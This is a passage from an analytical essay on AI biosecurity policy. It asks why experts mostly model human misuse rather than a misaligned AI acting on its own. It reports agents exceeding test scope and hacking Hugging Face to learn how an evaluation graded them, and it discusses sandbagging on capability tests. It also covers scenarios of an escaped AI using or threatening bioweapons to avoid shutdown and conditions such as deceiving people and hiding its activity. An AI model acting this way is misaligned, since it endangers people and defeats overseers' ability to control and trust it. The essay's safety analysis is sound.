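*AI and biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, 2024), an August 2024 article in *Science* by the Center's staff, calls on governments to require evaluation of a narrow class of biological models before release. The rules would initially cover models trained with very large amounts of computing power and biological data, and models trained with less computing power on especially sensitive data. Bloomfield and colleagues did not expect the models of 2024 to pose substantial risk by these tests.

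They add that officials may later need to evaluate models that can run laboratory experiments autonomously, even if those models weren't trained on biological data. Evaluators could test whether AI-enabled robots can make a harmless pathogen alone, and set thresholds based on the percentage of steps that AI has fully automated. Their concern is still with "malicious actors" who might make dangerous constructs without detection. Anita Cicero, the Center's deputy director and a co-author, also raised the risk of accidents when she spoke to Pillay (2024), in *AI Could One Day Engineer a Pandemic, Experts Warn*, saying that a well-intentioned researcher could develop a pathogen that then escapes. She thought oversight might have to widen if AI could do research autonomously, and imagined "100 million Chief Science Officers of Pfizer" working around the clock at 100 times human speed. Her example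 describes how much research AI could do, but not who would direct it.

In a late-2024 interview with The Cipher Brief, a national security news outlet, Inglesby said he was then more worried about governments with secret weapons programmes and trained scientists than about an untrained terrorist. He was also more worried about researchers who might build an AI-designed virus just to see whether it was as dangerous as predicted. He expected robotic cloud laboratories to leave humans "less and less in the loop", and wanted rules for how the different systems interact.

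The Center commented in September 2024 and again in March 2025 on draft guidance from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST had titled the draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, so it had framed the risk as misuse before anyone commented. The Center's one-page brief for Congress, *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)*, also gives "a malicious actor" as its example.

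In *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, her December testimony to a House subcommittee, Pannu (2025) describes a "bad actor", such as a terrorist group, and a researcher whose risky work causes an accidental outbreak. She also identifies a gap in the safety guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American biology. The guidelines assume that a researcher intentionally chooses each genetic change, which makes it possible to assess the experiment's risk. When a generative model produces the design, the researcher may not have chosen the changes. Pannu asked Congress to make NIH specify when a human expert should review such designs. These designs could cause harm without any harmful intent from the researcher or from the model, which only produces what the researcher requested.

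She also told the subcommittee that federal evaluators were testing LLMs for uplift but had not done the same for autonomous science systems or biological models.

The Center's next proposal, in February 2026, was about training data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) set it out in *Science*, after more than 100 researchers had endorsed a call for controls. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels by how much they would contribute to capabilities of concern. The lowest level, which includes the vast majority of biological data, would carry no restrictions. At the highest levels, approved researchers would run their code on the data in a secure computing environment and take away only checked results.

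The stated aim is to limit "deliberate and accidental misuse", and the proposed safeguards assume a human user. Data providers might look for unusual downloads in the week before someone leaves a job, or learn how each user types and moves the cursor. The benefit could extend beyond human misuse, because a model that never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous cannot supply that knowledge to a terrorist or to an AI agent. But this assumes that models need closely related data to acquire these capabilities, which Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong. If models can generalise well enough from other data, the levels will need revision.

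*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, late May 2026) proposes intervening earlier still, before anyone builds the model. A review would begin if developers could reasonably expect the model to have a capability of concern, or if they planned to train it on data from levels 1 to 4. Reviewers would weigh risks against benefits and recommend safeguards or, as a last resort, advise against building the model. Hanke and colleagues give more openly available models a higher risk score because "malicious actors" could use and modify them undetected. They admit that "reasonably anticipated" is a subjective standard and that academics, who would have to refer their own projects for review, might hesitate if funding was at stake.

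### Whether to regulate before the capability is understood

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, objected to the order of these steps. At a public event in 2024, she said people wrongly imagine that AI has made biological weapons easy to produce, according to Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules*. She argued that we "absolutely need to better understand the capability itself" before governments regulate biological models, and that no one could assess the risk without that understanding.

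Cicero replied at the same event that people should listen to what developers say about the next generation of models. She added that automated and remote laboratories might let people try to make a new pathogen by trial and error, with less need for expertise. Pannu answered more generally in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). She said forecasters have repeatedly failed to predict what AI will be able to do, so it is worth trying to prevent the worst case without knowing when it might happen.

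The two sides are closer on testing than on restrictions. Mandatory evaluations would provide some of the understanding that Ouagrham-Gormley wants, and Pannu and colleagues say it would be very informative to learn that most models lack the capabilities of concern. Her objection is stronger against controls on data, which would restrict researchers before anyone has established how much each type of data contributes. The Boston trial of novices also supports her view that laboratory work remains difficult. The Center's answer is strongest where a mistake can't be undone, since nobody can recall a dataset or a model after its release.

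### What the tests would reveal about an AI acting on its own

Neither a terrorist nor a misaligned agent can get AI help designing a pandemic pathogen if no available model can provide it, but both might once a model crosses that threshold. The Center's tests could therefore give some warning of an AI acting on its own initiative, although nobody designed them for that purpose. The proposed measurement of autonomous laboratory work would be the most useful, because an AI that can complete every step doesn't need a human accomplice.

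Tests of uplift would reveal less about what a model can do, because their results depend on the person as well as the model. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) describes evaluations at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which people asked GPT-4o for help with standard experimental tasks. A clumsy person may fail despite excellent advice, and an expert may succeed despite poor advice, so neither result shows what the AI could do with a robot.

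Most of the Center's later proposals concern biological models, which produce a design or a prediction when someone runs them. An AI that started a harmful project by itself would more likely be a general-purpose agent using one of these models as a tool. Testing the biological model would show how much it could contribute to such a project, but not whether an agent would seek it out.

For that, evaluators would need to know something about the agent's aims. Two agents could score the same on every capability test, yet one might stop and consult a person when its work became dangerous while the other carried on. To tell them apart, evaluators would have to give them the choice and watch what they did. A capability test is also accurate only if the AI tries its best. A system with some reason to hide an ability might fail on purpose, and its low score would look reassuring.

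*From capability uplift to capability governance* (Luhachack, Connell and Berger, 2026) argues that an agent's ability to act matters as well as its model's knowledge. By this reasoning, a less capable agent with a laboratory account could be a more urgent problem than a more capable agent without one. The paper suggests that ordinary guidance may be enough for an agent without tools, but that an agent with access to cloud laboratories, DNA ordering or robots may require formal controls. These could include human approval before the agent takes any action outside its own system, and logs that nobody can secretly alter.

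Bloomfield and colleagues want models evaluated before release because that is when strangers can start using them. But an AI with its own aims could act sooner, while its developer was still using it internally. The reviews that Hanke and colleagues propose would come early enough, but they rely on developers knowing what a model is for. That works for many biological models, which are built for a particular purpose. In general-purpose AI, Hanke and colleagues write, dangerous abilities such as devising biological weapons "emerge unintentionally", so a review of the plans could easily miss them.

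## Why an AI acting on its own is rarely modelled, and who does model it

Biosecurity experts rarely explain why they leave out an AI that tries to cause a catastrophe. The Johns Hopkins group explained why it doesn't try to predict attackers, and the NTI group explained why laboratory automation had far to go, but neither was discussing an AI with its own aims. Readers have to infer most of the reasons from how the experts work.

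People who build AI also often describe the danger as human misuse, so unfamiliarity with AI is not a good explanation for this framing. When journalists asked AI leaders in private which AI risk worried them most, almost all named a deadly pathogen. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) attributes this to a belief that advanced models could help "a bad actor" create one.

### Institutions, evidence and laboratory automation

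One likely reason, though this is an inference, is that the field's institutions deal with states and people. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids governments to develop or stockpile biological weapons, and a UN Security Council resolution of 2004 requires them to keep such weapons from terrorists and other non-state actors. Laboratory safety rules apply to staff and their employers. Experts who advise these institutions look for a party that someone can deter, inspect, prosecute or train. That was still true in late 2026. It would explain why experts rarely model an AI acting on its own, but it doesn't show that they are right to leave that case out. Governments could also hold companies and laboratories responsible for what their AI agents do, even if nobody asked the agents to do it.

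The experts' evidence is also mostly about people. Historical cases involve state programmes and violent sects, and uplift studies recruit human volunteers. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that current risk assessments often focus on "the human-AI interface". This focus probably keeps analysts from considering an AI attacker, since a study of novices can't show what an AI agent would do unasked, but this too is an inference.

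This reason has weakened since 2023, because researchers now have cases of agents causing harm that nobody requested. In one test, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the model's internet access on, and the test ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes a larger case, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an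 evaluation was grading them.

Neither incident involved biology. In both, agents working on tasks set by people used methods that nobody had approved. The incidents are therefore more like the danger described in NTI's 2025 statement, that agents might pursue science in unexpected ways, than like an AI that seeks to cause a catastrophe. AI safety researchers have largely treated them as alignment failures, while Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground between that view and the cybersecurity community's.

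The limits of laboratory automation are one reason experts rarely model an AI acting on its own, and they have partly stated it. Carter and colleagues wrote in 2023 that AI could automate only parts of biological research. They didn't offer this as grounds for ignoring an AI attacker, but an AI that needs a person at the bench is easy to think of as that person's tool. The limit still held for much laboratory work in 2026, when Teran thought research without human involvement might be up to a decade away. But this reason is weaker than it looks, because an AI could do without robots if it could get people to work for it.

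Caution about publishing may also play a part, though this too is an inference. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran the biosecurity programme at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, told 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, in 2025 how his team had studied threats to the food supply. Because a list of possible attacks would itself have been hazardous, the team asked a researcher to assume that every crop had died and work out how many people could still eat. This method doesn't require describing any attacker, human or AI.

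### Policy tools and separate chapters

Many of the available safeguards act on users and customers, which encourages experts to ask who the user is. This link is an inference, but AI industry documents show the same emphasis. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) is about malicious actors who misuse AI systems they have legitimate access to. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) write in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's safety policy had so far taken effect mainly for "high-stakes human misuse", while its commitments on risks from the model's own behaviour applied to future models.

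By August 2026, Anthropic was also describing safeguards against its own agents. The long chapter on misalignment in its *Risk Report* (2026) covers monitoring the company's internal use of its models and confining them during training and testing. These safeguards don't depend on identifying a malicious customer, so the lack of suitable tools is a weaker reason for leaving out an AI acting on its own than it was in 2023.

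The same report also shows how AI risk work separates misalignment from biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the report has three separate threat models: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also separates biological weapons from loss of control. This separation is at least as old as Sandbrink's paper. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the risks into malicious use, competitive pressure, organisational failures and rogue AIs, and discusses bioterrorism under malicious use.

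This separation is visible in a table of contents, but its effect on what experts model is harder to establish. An AI that makes a pathogen unasked belongs in both chapters, and specialists in each subject can reasonably leave it to the other group. The division is useful because someone who can judge a virology test may not know how to look for deception in a model, and vice versa. But it works only if somebody combines the results, because a model that looks tolerable in each chapter could still have both a dangerous ability and an inclination to use it.

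Some experts may also leave out the AI because they think it can't yet do much by itself. In September, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported the *International AI Safety Report*'s finding that present systems cannot cause loss of control. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, came to a related view in October, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their best guess was that the claim was right.

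Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, rather than that alignment training or safeguards had worked. Anthropic relies on all three, arguing that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

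If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, biosecurity experts had good reason in mid-2026 to put human attackers first. But that reason weakens as models become more capable, while confidence based on a model's aims or on reliable controls might last longer.

### RAND's extinction scenario and the rebuttal

RAND did model an AI as the attacker. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), a team of three tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team counted only the death of every human being as extinction. They examined whether an AI could cause this through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change, but did not assess whether it would try.

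That sets a very high bar. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. In the pathogen scenario, the AI would have to manage every stage from design to release, then find and kill the people who had isolated themselves. Across all its scenarios, the team concluded that an AI would fail unless it met four conditions:

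1. It has human extinction as its objective.
2. It controls the physical systems that create the threat.
3. It can persuade or deceive people into helping, and hide what it is doing.
4. It can keep operating after the people who maintain it are gone.

The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. It was less sure about pathogens. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the team's conclusion that it could not determine whether the scenario is a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out. Vermeer adds that someone could plausibly build an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps without intending to. He opposes halting AI development but recommends AI safety research and better pandemic surveillance.

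Biosecurity experts plan for much smaller events. The pandemic in NTI's Munich exercise killed 60 million people, far short of RAND's definition of extinction. An AI that caused a pandemic on that scale would not have to hunt down survivors, and enough people would remain to keep the power on, so the fourth condition might not apply. RAND's doubts about extinction are therefore weak evidence about whether an AI could cause the kind of catastrophe NTI and Johns Hopkins study.

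RAND also takes the AI's objective as given, although AI safety researchers disagree widely about whether an AI would develop such an objective. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) and *The Problem* (Bensinger, Soares, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2025) start from the AI's own aims and argue that superhuman systems would very likely pursue the wrong ones.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on these risks, answered RAND a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objects that an advanced AI would not be limited to three methods chosen by people less intelligent than it is. It also argues that RAND tested the wrong event, because an AI could take control without killing everyone and then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. As an example, it cites the Netherlands, a country of nine million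 that surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. On pathogens, it doubts that an AI would need capable robots, since it might hire or persuade people instead.

The argument about control is the better of the two main objections, because it describes a route to extinction that RAND's arithmetic doesn't cover. The Rotterdam comparison is weak because it leaves out the German army that had already invaded the Netherlands, and an AI would need something equivalent. The objection about methods is hard to assess because its proponents name no other method, and a commenter on the rebuttal asked for one. RAND's approach at least gives critics specific conditions to dispute. The Observatory approves of one of RAND's choices, the focus on capabilities rather than alignment. It reasons that an AI capable of taking control is dangerous whether the cause is misalignment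 or a human bad actor.

### Biosecurity work that includes the AI as an actor

Unlike most biosecurity documents, the Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief on agents and biological tools includes "Agentic systems/Loss of control" in its list of implications for "potential threat actors", alongside non-expert and expert actors. The brief warns that future agents may carry out parts of biological projects with little human involvement, which could make harmful activity harder to detect, interrupt or control.

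The entry names an AI where the other two name people, but it doesn't say that the AI might have harmful aims. It describes weaker supervision, much as Teran does in NTI's first horizon scan, and openly available models that could be modified to get round their safeguards. The Forum's practical advice would still help against a misaligned agent. The Forum recommends monitoring an agent's tool use, code and data access, because the signs of danger may not appear in any single exchange with a user. For riskier work, it suggests extra authorisation and human review.

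A January 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists stays closer to the usual frame in its summary of the danger. Much as Sandbrink does, it distinguishes "risk from diffusion" from "risk from amplification", in which specialised tools extend what sophisticated actors can do. Participants in the discussions behind the report were especially concerned that testing lags behind what the models can do, which would affect estimates of an AI attacker as much as estimates of a human one.

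In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Snyder-Beattie described a misaligned AI that has escaped from its developer but is not vastly more capable than people. It has little time, because other companies will soon build stronger systems. If it could survive without most of humanity, it might use biological weapons to stop its rivals from being built, even with a small chance of success. The worry in this account is about a weaker AI with few options, since a superintelligent one would have plenty. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, added that disease can't harm an AI, and that just threatening to use such a weapon might help it avoid being shut down.

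Wiblin also raised the objection that advanced AI makes biosecurity work pointless, because a well-aligned AI would devise better protection than people can and a hostile one would overwhelm whatever they had prepared. Snyder-Beattie answered that designing a weapon is mostly a matter of information, while protecting people requires manufacturing many physical objects. A weaker hostile AI could therefore be ready before a stronger friendly one had made enough masks and air filters. Stockpiling masks beforehand would remove much of that advantage.

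This is an argument about incentives, and no observed case supports it yet. Snyder-Beattie puts the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at 1% to 3%, but that estimate covers every cause. He also mentioned ChaosGPT as proof that people will build an AI with murderous aims for fun, but that example again involves a human. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) explicitly consider whether people are involved in a scenario in which AI kills nearly everyone and, if so, how many.

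### Four safeguards when nobody directs the AI

Most of the safeguards that biosecurity experts recommend were designed with a human attacker in mind. Some would work just as well without one.

| Safeguard | When a person directs the AI | When no person directs the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model refusals | The model can turn the person down | The outcome depends on the model's own aims |
| User verification | The provider can exclude people with no good reason for access | The check covers the account holder, who may not have chosen the task |
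| Synthesis screening | The provider checks the customer and the order | The check on the order still works, but the check on the customer is less informative |
| Pandemic preparedness | It limits the spread of disease | It limits the spread of disease, though the attack may be harder to stop |

Refusals are the safeguard most affected when an AI acts on its own. A model refuses when someone asks for something it shouldn't provide, but if an agent starts a project itself, there is no request to refuse, and only its own disposition would make it stop. Sandbrink's account of autonomous science, in which AI replaces human staff, raises the same problem. Filters that run separately from the model are more robust because they examine its output regardless of who wanted it, but they help only if the developer also applies them to its own internal agents. A misaligned agent might also need help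 from another model, which could still refuse.

User verification assumes that the person who passes the check also decides what to do with the tool. That is usually true when a scientist types a request into a design program, but less so when a scientist's agent works unsupervised for days. Verification would still keep out an agent with no approved user, a benefit that some of Carter and Butchello's interviewees noticed. For other agents, human approvals of the kind that Luhachack and colleagues suggest would check the agent's actions as well as the user's account.

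Synthesis screening works better against an AI acting on its own, because a company can compare an order with known hazards without knowing why anyone wants the DNA. Snyder-Beattie values screening partly because someone with alarming instructions from a model must still obtain physical materials. An AI would need them too. Checks on customers are less dependable, because an AI agent could choose what an honest laboratory orders. The Frontier Model Forum includes screening among the protections it wants outside the AI system, because recent experiments suggest that security built into individual biological tools is unlikely to be enough.

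Snyder-Beattie's *The Four Pillars* proposes general defences that should work even against pandemic threats nobody has foreseen: protective equipment, protected buildings, early detection and medical treatment. The reusable respirator he showed Wiblin filters out 99% of particles and keeps for 20 years. It also filters the wearer's exhaled breath, so when two people both wear one, exposure between them falls by a factor of about 10,000. He estimated that one for every person on Earth would cost $50 billion to $100 billion. He also thinks such defences could make biological weapons less appealing to an AI by lowering the chance that an attack would succeed.

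Even Snyder-Beattie's plan for these defences assumes that the attacks will stop once the world turns its attention to whoever is responsible. He thinks that is reasonable for a terrorist or a state, but finds an AI more frightening because it might be spread across many servers or trick people into making weapons they believe are treatments. It might also use cyberattacks or drones at the same time. A stockpile of masks would still save lives, but might be needed for much longer.

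People who rely mainly on these physical measures lose little by framing the threat as misuse. Masks, outbreak detection and checks on DNA orders work whether the attacker is a human or an AI. Governments can justify them by the risk of terrorism or natural disease, so experts can support them whether or not they expect misalignment. After RAND exercises on the arrival of advanced AI, *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) recommended better biological surveillance and early warning.

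Framing the risk as human misuse leaves out more of what matters to people who rely on prevention, on which Snyder-Beattie said his programme spent most of its money. Prevention includes training models to refuse, and a model's refusals are only as reliable as its aims. Neither uplift studies nor the Johns Hopkins capability tests measure those aims, and the people who try to measure them are not yet confident in the results. Jurkovic and colleagues accepted that the risk was low but still called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk, and examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.
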